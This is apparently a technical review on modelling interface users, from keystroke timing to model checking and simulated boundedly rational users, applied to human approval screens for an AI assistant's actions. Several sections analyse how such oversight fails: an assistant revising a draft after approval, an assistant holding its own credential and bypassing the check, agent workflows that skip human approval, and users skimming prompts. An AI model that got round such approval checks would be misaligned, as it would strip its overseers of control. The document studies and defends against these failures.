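The simulation then types a set of real mobile emails letter by letter, adding up the times. At the baseline times, changing only the strategy for using suggestions moved the result from 8.8 words a minute slower than typing without them to 2.9 words a minute faster. The best strategy was to look at the suggestions only for words of at least six letters, and only after typing three letters. It saved 9.4% of keystrokes. Strategies that saved over 40% were slower than ignoring the suggestions, so a designer who chose the strategy that saved the most keystrokes would have slowed typing down.

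The break-even condition follows from the steps of the simulation. Suppose a word has L letters, the user has typed k of them, and the suggestion is right with probability p. Looking costs T_react every time. If the suggestion is right, the user skips the remaining L − k letters, and the tap that selects the word replaces the space that would have followed it. On average, a look saves time only if:

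p × (L − k) × T_key > T_react

When the user has typed three letters of a six-letter word, a correct suggestion saves 0.78 seconds, but any suggestion takes 0.45 seconds, so suggestions must be right more than 58% of the time to save time on average. Under the best strategy, they were right 63% of the time. A five-letter word would need 87%. For a four-letter word, even a perfect suggestion loses time, because it saves only 0.26 seconds. Kristensson and Müllners suggest that a keyboard could show no suggestions until the user has typed at least two letters.

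The same reasoning works for larger suggestions. Suppose an assistant drafts a 50-word reply that would take the user 75 seconds to type. Reading the draft at 240 words a minute takes 12.5 seconds, so drafts save time as long as the user can send more than one in six of them unchanged. But this calculation assumes that a wrong suggestion wastes only the time spent looking at it. That is reasonable for a word the user ignores, but not for a message that goes to the wrong person. The drafts also appear more worthwhile the less carefully people read them. If the user glances at each draft for two seconds, the break-even rate falls below 3%. A team that judged its assistant by time saved would therefore favour designs that lead people to skim the drafts.

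### Claims about time, and claims about people

For the approval screen, a timing model can support the claim that a practised user who has already decided will act faster with one design than with another. For example, if the user's hand is already on the keyboard, a shortcut replaces 1.3 seconds of pointing and clicking with a 0.2-second keypress, which saves 44 seconds over forty prompts. Project Ernestine is good evidence that such comparisons can hold up in real work, provided the analyst has found the steps that determine the total time. A prediction of the time itself needs a margin of at least 20%, and the errors for individual call types suggest that the margin for any single task should be much wider.

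Yang and Wang (2026) keep to this limit in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*. In their system, an AI agent turns an engineer's written brief into a design problem for a numerical solver. They report measured response times separately from the modelled effort of the user's actions, and leave usability to a later study with participants.

The method does not model learning, beyond offering a second set of assumptions for beginners. It represents judgement only as a mental operator of 1.35 seconds, whether the user is right or wrong to approve. John and Kieras mention an earlier review that listed fatigue among the gaps in cognitive modelling and expressed doubt that such models could address whether users accept a system. Trust could be represented only through the selection rule. After 39 harmless prompts, a user may well stop opening the details, and the model will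 correctly predict the time for the fortieth only if the analyst already knows whether that has happened.

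## Proving an interface safe against a modelled operator

A keystroke-level model times a sequence of steps that the analyst has chosen. Many dangerous faults appear only when steps happen in an order nobody thought of, such as when a user clicks a button just as the machine changes the button's function. Model checking searches every order the model allows. The analyst describes the interface and its user, whom this field calls the operator, as state machines, which consist of variables and rules for how their values may change. The analyst then writes down a property that must always hold, and a program called a model checker explores every state the rules can reach. If some state breaks the property, the program prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to that state. If the search finishes without finding a counterexample, it has proved that the property holds for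 the model.

### The draft that changed before the click

Suppose the assistant shows the user a draft email for approval. A small model of this approval screen needs five variables: the version the assistant currently holds, the version on the screen, the version the user last read, the version on the screen when the user clicked approve, and the version sent. The assistant may revise the draft at any time before it is sent, and the screen may refresh at any time before the click. The modelled user follows the correct procedure of reading the draft and then clicking approve. After the click, the system sends whatever version the assistant holds.

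Analysts usually write the property in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. With G meaning "at every step", the property here is:

G (sent = none or sent = approved)

The model checker finds a sequence that breaks it:

| Step | Held | On screen | Read | Approved | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | none | none | none |
| User reads the draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
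| Assistant revises it | 2 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| User clicks approve | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| System sends the email | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The user did everything right. A usability test would reveal this fault only if a revision happened to occur in the few seconds between the user's reading and clicking, and somebody then compared the sent email with the approved one.

The fix is to tie the approval to the version displayed. The system has to compare the approved version with the current draft at the moment of sending, because the assistant could still revise the draft after the user clicks but before the email goes out. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design. The approval record contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, and any later change to the content voids the approval. A separate component makes the comparison,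 and only that component holds the credential needed to carry out the action. If the assistant had its own credential, it could bypass the check. According to the paper, coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials.

With this check in the model, the system sends a draft only when the version it holds matches the one the user approved. Otherwise it cancels the approval, shows the new draft and asks again. The property now holds in every reachable state, so the proof certifies that no modelled sequence sends a version the user did not approve. The proof applies to the real software only if the software behaves like the model. For example, the model treats comparing and sending as a single step, so a program that compares the draft and then fetches it again before sending could still send an unapproved version.

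The proof does not show that anyone read the approved version. Suppose the user reads draft 1, the assistant revises it, the screen refreshes to draft 2 and the user clicks. Draft 2 is both approved and sent, so the property holds, although the user has read only draft 1. A stronger property would catch this:

G (sent = none or sent = read)

The team could satisfy the stronger property by freezing the display while the user decides, but the proof assumes that the user reads every draft before clicking.

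### Operators who make mistakes

A proof that an interface is safe when the operator follows a correct procedure doesn't cover operators who deviate from it. Analysts often take this procedure from task descriptions much like those of GOMS. They can instead let the modelled operator do anything the interface accepts. That finds every hazard, but also sequences of actions no one would ever perform, and some systems can never pass. For example, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) point out in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* that a pilot can always crash the aircraft.

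Their own method lies between these extremes. It automatically replaces each action in a correct procedure with a set of options. The operator can perform the action, omit it, repeat it, or perform some other available action before it, after it or in its place. Combinations of these options produce steps in the wrong order. A counter limits the total number of errors, since an operator who could make unlimited errors could do anything.

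Bolton and colleagues tried the method on a model of a radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron beam and an X-ray mode, which needs about 100 times the beam current and a spreader to make the beam safe. The property was that the beam must never fire at X-ray power with the spreader out of place. With a correct operator the property held, and the search took less than a second. With one error allowed, the model checker found this sequence in 44 seconds:

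1. The operator needs the electron beam but presses X by mistake. The machine moves the spreader into place and sets X-ray power.
2. The operator sees the wrong treatment data, goes back and presses E.
3. The machine moves the spreader out of the way, but the power takes longer to change.
4. The operator confirms the treatment, waits until the screen reports that the beam is ready, and fires. The power is still at the X-ray level.

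The modelled operator noticed the slip and corrected it properly, but the patient still received the X-ray beam without the spreader. Bolton and colleagues changed the design so that the beam is not ready until the power is right. In the revised model, the patient never received the X-ray beam without the spreader when the operator made up to four errors.

The discovered fault closely resembles one in the real Therac-25. It is good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that the method finds unknown hazards, because the analysts already knew which outcome to prohibit. The method also leaves out timing errors, such as acting too early or too late. When the modelled operator reaches a situation that the procedure does not cover, the model checker stops exploring that path, whereas a real person would try something else.

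On the approval screen, generated errors separate the faults a designer can fix from those they cannot. If the user of the frozen-display version is allowed one mistake, and that mistake is a repeated click, the model checker finds a new fault. The user reads draft 1, the assistant revises it, and the user double-clicks. The system rejects the first click because the draft has changed, and shows draft 2. The second click approves draft 2, which goes out unread. The team can prevent this by keeping the button inactive until the user opens the new draft.

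If the user's mistake is to skip reading the draft, no redesign will satisfy the stronger property, because the interface can make the user open the draft and scroll to the end but can't make them read it. The original property, that the sent version is the approved one, holds however many errors the user makes, because the system enforces it when it sends the draft. Proofs about an interface are therefore most dependable when they assume as little as possible about the user.

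Operators also make mistakes about when a procedure applies. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generate these errors by having the modelled operator misapply the conditions that govern its activities. On the approval screen, a user could mistake an outside recipient for a colleague and so skip the check that outside recipients require.

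### Operators with the wrong picture of the machine

An operator can carry out every step as intended and still be wrong about what the machine is doing. In mode confusion, the operator believes the machine is in a different mode from its actual one. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) looks for mode confusion by modelling the operator's beliefs as a state machine, running it alongside a state machine of the actual system, and searching for any sequence of events after which the two disagree.

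The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and armed a function called altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off at the chosen height. As the aircraft neared that height, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with the capture function still disarmed. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

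In Rushby's model, the pilot expects capture, once armed, to stay armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot disarms it. The model checker took 0.24 seconds to find the captain's sequence. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed, but the search found a new disagreement, because telling the autopilot to hold its current height now disarmed capture. After Rushby fixed that, the search found that if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off, the pilot would think capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would continue to level off. After one more change, the models of the pilot and the autopilot agreed. Rushby did not know whether the autopilot model matched the real autopilot, and used it only to illustrate the method.

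Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment. The model checker found many failures. Rushby then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot consult it before every action. The pilot's belief could still be wrong between actions, but Rushby considered that harmless and checked only that the two machines agreed after each action. That check found no errors. But the cockpit in the NASA study already had a display that changed when capture disarmed, and the captain turned the dial a tenth of a second later, too soon to have reacted to it. Rushby says the approach cannot address problems caused by excessive demands on an operator's attention.

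Rushby was looking for faults, not trying to prove their absence, so the modelled beliefs only had to be plausible. A design that could surprise a reasonable pilot is worth re-examining, even if few pilots think that way. Certification needs more, because a search that finds no faults covers only operators who hold the modelled beliefs. For example, a user might believe that a click on an approval screen approves a single message, while the assistant treats it as permission for every later message to the same person. A model checker would find that the assistant can send a second message without asking, but only if the analyst had included the user's belief in the model.

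### Too many states, and open-ended text

The number of states grows quickly with the number of drafts. With two drafts, the five variables of the approval model have 108 possible combinations of values. With ten drafts they have 133,100, and with a hundred about ten billion, although many of these are unreachable. Bolton and colleagues found that the number of states also grew with the number of operator errors allowed, roughly exponentially. A task of just two actions, with 16 actions available to the operator and up to eight errors, exhausted their computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

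No model checker could list every email an assistant might write, so the approval model replaces the text with a version number, much as Rushby recorded whether the aircraft was near its target height and ignored the height itself. This works because the property depends only on whether two versions are the same. However, the model cannot represent an email's content. In the invoice scenario, where the assistant asks to send an auditor raw data instead of summary totals, both properties would hold if the user read the prompt and approved exactly the file that was sent.

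Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of AI agents. One approach they describe treats the language model as an unpredictable component and proves properties of the program around it. None of the studies applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. A property can also be written incorrectly, in which case proving it gives false assurance. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, an older model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Newer models may do much better.

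Checking the program around the language model can be quick and useful. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) use the code that defines an agent to build a graph of the steps it can take. To test whether every route to a sensitive tool passes through human approval, their program deletes the approval steps and checks whether the tool is still reachable. Of 18 example workflows, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. Xavier and colleagues built the examples themselves, so the figure can't show how common the fault is in practice. The method also needs a graph fixed in advance, so it can't check agents that plan their steps as they go. The graph includes the human approval step but doesn't model what the person does there.

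### Trust, workload and how often errors happen

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) compares models of operators, mainly in aviation. Wang and Pinto find formal models of tasks, cognition, errors, mode confusion and beliefs. Workload is less explored, though one project turned a stretch of simulated air traffic into a formal model and searched similar situations for overloads and conflicts. The models of trust they list are all simulations, which test some cases but not all. One represents an operator's choice between manual and automatic control as a random process shaped by trust and self-confidence. They also report a lack of formal models for people who work with autonomous systems, as opposed to automation with a limited set of tasks.

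An analyst could add trust to the model of the approval screen with a rule that the user stops reading after twenty harmless prompts. The analyst would have to get that number from experiments with people, as with the timing models.

Most of these proofs also show only what can happen, not how often, so they cannot support a claim such as "users approve fewer than 10% of violating actions". *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, by Bolton, Zheng and Kang, addresses this by assigning probabilities to the operator's errors. It was the only formal work in Wang and Pinto's comparison that handled probability. The calculation can be exact, but its result is only as accurate as the error rates the analyst puts in, and those have to come from people.

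According to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that people and automation control jointly, building human models that can support formal safety guarantees is still a major challenge because human cognition varies, depends on context and is only partly observable. The paper's method learns a simplified model of the human and computes a strategy for the automation that is safe against that model. Because the proof covers only the simplified model, the method then tests the strategy in simulation against a fuller cognitive model.

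## Building a boundedly rational user

A keystroke-level model can predict how long a user who opens the details will take, and a model checker can show what goes wrong if the user skips them, but with both methods the analyst decides in advance what the user does. Under computational rationality, the theory that Oulasvirta and colleagues set out, a learning algorithm calculates the user's behaviour instead, by searching for the behaviour that earns the most reward for a user with the stated limits.

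### A user who searches menus

Chen, Bailly and colleagues (2015), in *The Emergence of Interactive Behaviour*, modelled a person looking for a command in a drop-down menu. Older models of this task contained hand-written rules, such as "look at the next item" or "jump to an item at random", and their simulated users could do nothing else. Chen and colleagues wrote no such rules. They specified four things:

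- Task environment: the simulated user practises on menus that resemble real ones. An earlier survey of 1,049 menus from 60 Mac applications supplied their typical lengths and groupings, and 31 people rated how likely pairs of items were to appear close together.
- Perception and memory: the simulated user can read an item only by looking straight at it. It can make out the length of that item with probability 0.95, and of the items just above and below with probability 0.89. It remembers everything it has seen.
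- Actions and costs: it can look at any item, select the item it is looking at, or close the menu. A look takes 400 milliseconds, plus about 40 for a short eye movement.
- Reward: it gains 10,000 points for the right selection and loses 10,000 for a wrong one. Each millisecond costs one point.

The program then found the best policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It began by acting at random and kept a running estimate of how many points each action would lead to in each situation. After 20 million practice menus, its performance had stopped improving. The final policy was to take the action with the highest estimate. Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning only to find the best policy, not to explain how people learn.

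The reward determines how much time the simulated user will take to avoid an error. A right selection is worth 20,000 points more than a wrong one, equivalent to 20 seconds, so another look is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 2.2 percentage points. The resulting user was 99% accurate. If the modeller had set the difference at 1,000 points instead of 20,000, another look would have had to raise that chance by more than about 44 percentage points, and the same program would have produced a much hastier user.

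In menus grouped by meaning, the simulated user came to look at the first item of a group to judge whether the rest was worth reading, and skipped the group if it was not. Chen and colleagues compared how often its gaze landed on the target at each menu position with human eye-tracking data from *Model of visual search and selection time in linear menus*, by Bailly, Oulasvirta and colleagues, though they do not restate how many people took part. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the model scored 0.84 for alphabetical menus, 0.80 for grouped menus and 0.65 for unordered menus. It did badly when the target was the first item of an unordered menu, and it overestimated how much alphabetical order helps. For search times, the model got the direction of the effects right.

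The simulated user's speed also depended on which menus it had practised on. A policy learned on alphabetical menus was faster on those than on the others, and a policy learned on grouped menus was faster on grouped ones. Similarly, on the approval screen, a simulated user trained where half of all proposed actions are violations, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, should learn to be more watchful than one trained where one in fifty is. The team therefore has to know roughly how often its assistant proposes a violation before it can compute a realistic user.

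### Acting on a belief

A menu shows everything the user needs, if the user looks, but the approval screen may not show the most important fact, which is whether the proposed action breaks an instruction. The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The user cannot see the state of the world directly, but receives an observation that depends on it. The user then forms a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and chooses an action based on that belief. The action brings a reward and may change the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

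Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, write the process as a list of seven items, (S, A, T, R, O, Ω, γ). On the approval screen they might stand for the following:

| Symbol | Meaning | Approval screen |
|---|---|---|
| S | possible states | the proposed action breaks an instruction, or does not |
| A | possible actions | approve, reject, open the details |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | probability of the next state | how likely the next proposal is to be a violation |
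| R(s, a) | reward | value of finished work, minus harm and time |
| Ω | possible observations | what the prompt and the details can display |
| O(o \| s) | probability of an observation in a given state | how often a violation involves an outside recipient |
| γ | weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones | how much trouble next week counts today |

After each observation, the user updates the belief b by Bayes' rule:

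b_t(s_t) ∝ O(o_t | s_t) × Σ T(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) × b_{t−1}(s_{t−1})

The sum runs over all previous states and gives the user's expectation before looking. The factor O updates that expectation with what the user sees. Suppose one action in fifty is a violation, and the prompt shows an outside recipient for 60% of violations and 10% of harmless actions. When the user sees an outside recipient, the two products are 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 and 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, so the probability of a violation rises from 2% to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098) ≈ 11%. A perfectly rational user would still be 89% sure that the action is harmless, even though outside recipients are six times as common among violations.

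The policy depends on Q*(b, a), the total reward the user can expect after taking action a with belief b and acting well from then on:

π*(a | b) ∝ exp(τ × Q*(b, a))

The number τ sets how consistently the user picks the better action. Zhu and colleagues report results for τ = 3, where a user with two options chooses the better one 95% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, but only 57% of the time if it is worth 0.1 more. The simulated user therefore makes most of its errors when the options differ little in value.

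### A user who forgets

Zhu and colleagues added a faulty memory to this scheme. Their simulated user does not keep the true history of observations and actions. It keeps a version h̃ that changes at every step:

h̃_t ~ f_θ(h̃_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

Here f_θ is a random process that can corrupt old memories as well as new ones, and θ is the cognitive bound, in this case the rate of forgetting. The ordinary belief update no longer works, because it absorbs each observation into the belief and never returns to it. A user who forgets an observation should also lose the belief that rested on it. The model therefore recomputes the belief at every step from whatever is left in memory:

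b̃_t(s_t) ∝ Σ p(s_0) O(õ_0 | s_0) × Π O(õ_i | s_i) T(s_i | s_{i−1}, ã_{i−1})

The tildes mark remembered observations and actions, which may differ from the real ones. The sum runs over every possible sequence of earlier states, and the product, over steps 1 to t, measures how well each sequence fits the memories. The policy has the same form as before, π*(a | b̃; θ) ∝ exp(τ × Q*(b̃, a; θ)), but each θ has its own learned Q*. The simulated user treats its surviving memories as accurate, but its policy suits someone whose memory has always worked this way.

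The model was tested in a T-shaped maze on a grid. The simulated user starts in the hallway and sees only the nine squares around it. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and each arm at the top ends in an object, only one of which matches the one in the room. Reaching the matching object earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and anything else earns nothing. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object in the room has probability θ of being lost, so a sighting survives four steps with probability (1 − θ)⁴.

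| θ | Survival of one sighting over four rounds | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Steps down, sees the object and goes straight to the matching arm |
| 0.4 | 13% | Looks at the object repeatedly before leaving |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | Sets off, forgets, and goes back to check before it turns |
| 1 | 0% | Ignores the room and picks an arm at random |

Repeated looks help because the memory of each sighting fades independently. At θ = 0.4, a simulated user that looks on three successive steps has about a 23% chance of still remembering at least one sighting four rounds after the start of the last look.

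In the maze, checking increases with forgetfulness and then stops, because a user who forgets everything immediately gains nothing by looking. A modeller writing rules by hand might have assumed that more forgetful people always check more. Something similar could happen on an approval screen if the user has to go back to an earlier message to find the original instruction. Displaying the instruction next to the buttons would remove the problem. The log and consequence screens display it, and people approved fewer unsafe actions on them than with the short prompt. This result fits the model but only weakly supports it, because those screens also showed other facts that the short prompt left out.

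Zhu and colleagues validated the model only on simulated users. The four behaviours are representative runs that they judged intuitively plausible. They showed that a program could recover θ from a simulated user's actions, and they trained an AI assistant to help such users. The assistant mostly did not intervene with users who had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. Whether real people would benefit from the same policy is unknown. Zhu and colleagues expect their memory process to be too simple for realistic users, and they note that the simulated user already knows how the maze works.

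### Moving the user to a new keyboard

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *CRTypist* that earlier models are poor at predicting what happens when someone who types 28 words a minute with one finger switches to two thumbs, changes the keyboard layout or turns on auto-correction. A GOMS model needs new hand-written rules, and writing them requires detailed knowledge of how people behave in the new situation. A model trained on recordings of people typing is tied to the device and skill level in those recordings.

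CRTypist works directly from an image of the keyboard. One module moves the simulated eyes, which see sharply only in the centre, and another moves the fingers, which sometimes miss. A third keeps a decaying belief about the text typed so far. A supervising policy decides where to look and what to press, and earns reward for typing the right phrase quickly. Like a person, the simulated user cannot proofread while its eyes are guiding a finger. People typing with one finger look at the keyboard about 70% of the time and glance up at the text roughly four times in a 20-character sentence.

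Shi and colleagues report that CRTypist reproduced human speed, error correction and proofreading at least as well as the best previous model. They also ran it on screenshots of real keyboards, on new layouts and with auto-correction. It predicts practised performance but not how a person acquires the skill.

CRTypist's simulated fingers could slip, but slips are only one source of error. Its successor, Typoist, described by Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, inserts, omits, substitutes and transposes letters. *AI that mirrors how humans behave can drive better designs*, an announcement from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), lists three causes: a slip of the finger, a lapse in which the typist forgets to press a key, and a mistake in which the typist misreads the screen and misses a typo. The policy then sets how much attention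 goes to finding and fixing these errors, depending on how much the user cares about them. On an approval screen, a user can likewise hit the wrong button, forget to check the recipient, or misread the file name.

WSTypist, a 2026 model in this line, simulates people using word suggestions. Kristensson and Müllners had studied this behaviour with strategies set by hand. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) makes looking at the suggestions one of the policy's choices, so the policy must balance it against typing and proofreading.

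These simulated users can be applied to an untested design because the model describes the person separately from the screen. If a team moves the original instruction from the approval prompt to a second page, it changes what the simulated user can see and how long each action takes. The rate of forgetting and the reading speed stay the same, and the computer works out whether opening the second page is worthwhile. The user's behaviour also has to be worked out again when the assistant changes. *Towards machines that understand people* (Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta, 2023) argues that an agent that cooperates with people has to predict how they will adapt to its actions, as well as estimate their current state. For example, an assistant that begins to ask only about risky actions gives its user a reason to read each prompt more carefully.

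### Simulated muscles in a real game

*SIM2VR* (Fischer, Ikkala and colleagues, 2024) connected a simulated right arm with 32 muscles to a virtual-reality game, so that simulated and human players used the same software. In the game, targets pop up on a grid and the player has one second to hit each with a hammer. Twelve people played a version that counted only hits above a minimum speed, and six played a version without that requirement.

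In the first version, the simulated players' hit rates fell within the range of the twelve people's at every difficulty level. The people varied a good deal, so this was a lenient test. More usefully, raising the difficulty from medium to hard increased misses but not hits for both simulated and human players, and a designer could have learned this from the simulation before recruiting anyone.

When slow hits counted, the simulated player held the hammer close to the targets instead of drawing it back. It scored 195 hits in a hard round, compared with 102 in the version with the minimum speed. One of the six people did the same and another did something similar, but the other four played much as people had in the first version. The simulation correctly showed that players might exploit the design, but it wrongly predicted how the typical player would behave.

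The simulated user's predictions of effort were unreliable. People found high targets more tiring than low or middle ones. Fischer and colleagues trained two simulated players with the same body and reward, one on random targets and the other on targets chosen to address its current weaknesses. The first player also tired most with high targets, but the second tired least with them because it had learned to move its shoulder less. There may be more than one good policy, and small changes in training can determine which one the computer finds.

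Training has become much faster since then. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) cut training time on a standard pointing task from 6.9 hours to about ten minutes with a specialised set-up and 36 minutes with a general one. The movements followed Fitts' law (people take longer to reach smaller or more distant targets) with a fit of 0.89. The team collected no new recordings of human movement, and its workshop with 12 interaction researchers tested whether novices could use the tool. The paper also cites another team's complaint of "poor generalizability" in the simulator that SIM2VR extends, where even changing the length of the arm required manual tuning and retraining.

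### Predicting how people use an AI's explanations

The model closest to an approval screen is the Cognitive XAI (explainable AI)-Adaptive Model, or CoXAM. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built it in *Rules or Weights?* to compare ways of explaining an AI's decisions. The AI used six measurements to sort wines or mushrooms into two types. One explanation gave a weight for each measurement, so a person could multiply each measurement by its weight, add the results and check whether the total was positive. Another was a decision tree, a set of rules such as "if alcohol is above 11, go right". A hybrid condition mixed the two.

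Participants did two tasks, each with and without the explanation in view. In the forward task, they predicted the AI's answer. In the counterfactual task, they changed one measurement to make the AI give the other answer.

Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while doing these tasks and identified seven strategies. For the forward task, some students did rough arithmetic with the weights, some relied on a feeling for which measurements mattered, and some traced the tree. For the counterfactual task, they worked the arithmetic backwards, used the same feeling in reverse, pushed a measurement past a threshold in the tree, or repeated a change they had made before.

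CoXAM chooses among these strategies on every trial. In the forward task with weights, a decision goes roughly like this:

1. A controller selects a strategy, the measurements to consider and the amount of effort a.
2. The simulated user reads the weights, at one second each, or recalls them. Recall uses a formula from ACT-R, in which the strength of a memory is ln(Σ Δt^−0.5), minus a penalty for mismatches and plus random noise. Each Δt is the time since one use of the memory. A weight last read 40 seconds ago has a strength of −1.84, and reading it again 10 seconds ago raises that to −0.75. Recall fails if the strength is below a threshold.
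3. The strategy combines the weights w and measurements x into evidence, e = |Σ wx| ÷ Σ |wx|. This is 1 when every measurement points the same way and 0 when they cancel out.
4. The simulated user picks the answer the evidence favours with a probability of about 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2ae/ν²)), where ν is mental noise. The average thinking time is about (a/e) × tanh(ae/ν²). On 5% of trials it answers at random.

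The controller learns by reinforcement to maximise the value V = U − γ × T, where U is the probability of a correct answer, T is the time in seconds and γ is now the penalty per second. With e = 0.5 and ν = 1, doubling the effort from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the favoured answer from 73% to 88% but takes 3.3 times as long. If that answer is correct, the extra effort is worthwhile only when the penalty is below about 7 percentage points of accuracy per second.

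Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people online for the main study, and each did 40 trials of both tasks. People who had the tree in view predicted the AI's answer correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. When they had to remember the tree, both figures fell to 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. The counterfactual task was harder. For wine, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with only 26.8% for people with the tree.

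CoXAM reproduced these patterns well. Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility, its accuracy in the forward task correlated with people's at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. In the counterfactual task, the correlation was 0.72 and the error 5.5 points. However, Rawshan and colleagues tuned the model's memory threshold, time cost and noise (or, for counterfactuals, the margin by which a change overshoots) to each participant's trials, then compared the simulated accuracy with that of the same participants. In the FDA's terms, this is calibration evidence, and it does not show how well the model would predict new people or a new explanation.

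Matching the average is also easier than predicting individual answers. The likelihood scores for the forward task imply that, on a typical trial, the tuned model gave the participant's actual answer a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. That may be enough for choosing between two explanations, but it would not identify which prompts a particular user will get wrong.

The model can also help explain its results. In the hybrid condition, the model favoured tracing the tree even for wine, where relying on a feeling for the weights was slightly more accurate, because tracing took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1. When the tree was the explanation, the model attributed about 43% of counterfactual trials to repeating an earlier change, which was the least accurate strategy but a fast one. These explanations are inferred from the fitted model, as nobody asked the 340 participants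 how they reached each answer.

The study has two limitations as evidence about approval screens. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 further people who failed a comprehension check, so the simulated users represent the roughly half of recruits who understood the explanations, but a company can't exclude customers who don't understand them. Participants also only had to work out what the AI would do, whereas someone approving an action has to judge whether the AI should do it. Rawshan and colleagues say that modelling joint decisions would require adding a second mental model, of the right answer, and trust in the AI. They recommend CoXAM for forming hypotheses and catching bad explanations before a study, but do not intend it to replace studies with people.

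### What the modeller left out

A computed policy is only as good as the description it came from, and the reward is often the hardest part of that description to get right. Fischer and colleagues report that there are no general guidelines for choosing it. When they trained simulated players on another game, a high penalty for effort produced a player who moved little besides the wrist, and a low penalty produced exaggerated swings and some implausible postures. For the approval screen, the team has to decide how heavily the reward penalises an unsafe approval relative to the seconds spent reading, and this largely determines whether the simulated user checks or accepts. Real users may also have goals that the team never thought of, such as clearing every prompt before a meeting.

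The simulated user can only take the actions on its list. If the list contains only approve, reject and open the details, training can't produce a user who turns the prompts off, or who asks the assistant whether the action is safe and believes the answer. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by building menu search out of single glances, which can combine into strategies nobody wrote down. CoXAM is more restricted because its seven strategies came from 24 students at one university. Rawshan and colleagues warn that strategies have to come from representative users, or the simulated decisions may be spurious.

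A user's knowledge is especially hard to model when the user is working with an AI assistant, because the assistant can propose almost anything. To recognise the violation in the invoice scenario, a user must know that raw invoice rows reveal more than summary totals. Chen and colleagues could rely on people's ratings of how menu items relate to one another, but no set of ratings covers every message an assistant might write. One solution is to have a language model interpret the messages while the cognitive model keeps its explicit limits. According to FCAI, a model called Chartist reads charts this way, combining simulated eye movements with a language model that interprets what the eyes land on. Rawshan and colleagues suggest a similar approach for CoXAM's controller.

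Most of these models also describe a user who has finished adapting. In *Modeling How Menu Search Strategies Develop with Experience*, Bailly, Duarte and colleagues found menu search hard to predict because people change strategy with practice, from scanning item by item to remembering where a command is. Anthropic's testers changed too, catching fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A simulated user with a fixed policy and a fixed belief about how often the assistant oversteps would not show this decline. The modeller could let the simulated user learn that rate from the prompts it sees, but would then have to find out how quickly people learn it.

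Researchers do not yet agree on how closely such a user has to match people. In *Mind & Motion*, a workshop proposal on combining cognitive and biomechanical models, Fleig, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe consensus on how to benchmark and evaluate user simulations as an important missing step. They doubt that one benchmark could suit every use, because uses differ so much in the scope and accuracy they require.

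## Fitting the model to people and testing the fit

A model of a boundedly rational user needs values for parameters such as how long one look takes or how quickly a memory fades. Chen and colleagues took most of their values from published studies. The alternative is to find the values that would make the model behave as people did at an interface.

### Fitting without a likelihood

Statisticians normally fit a model using a likelihood, a formula for the probability of the observed data under each possible setting of the parameters. Modellers can seldom compute one for a simulated user. If a log shows only that someone took 1.2 seconds to click a menu item, the modeller would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of eye movements that could have ended in that click, under a policy learned in training. It is much easier to run the simulation forwards and generate behaviour from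 a given setting of the parameters.

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) needs only forward runs. To estimate how quickly users of the approval screen forget an instruction, a team would work as follows:

1. Write down a prior, which states how plausible each rate of forgetting is before seeing the data.
2. Draw a rate from the prior and train a simulated user with it.
3. Run that user through the prompts the human participants saw, and reduce the result to a few summaries, such as the median decision time and the share of prompts where the user opened the details.
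4. Keep the rate if the summaries are close to the human ones, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat many times. The rates that survive approximate the posterior, which shows how plausible each rate is given both the prior and the data.

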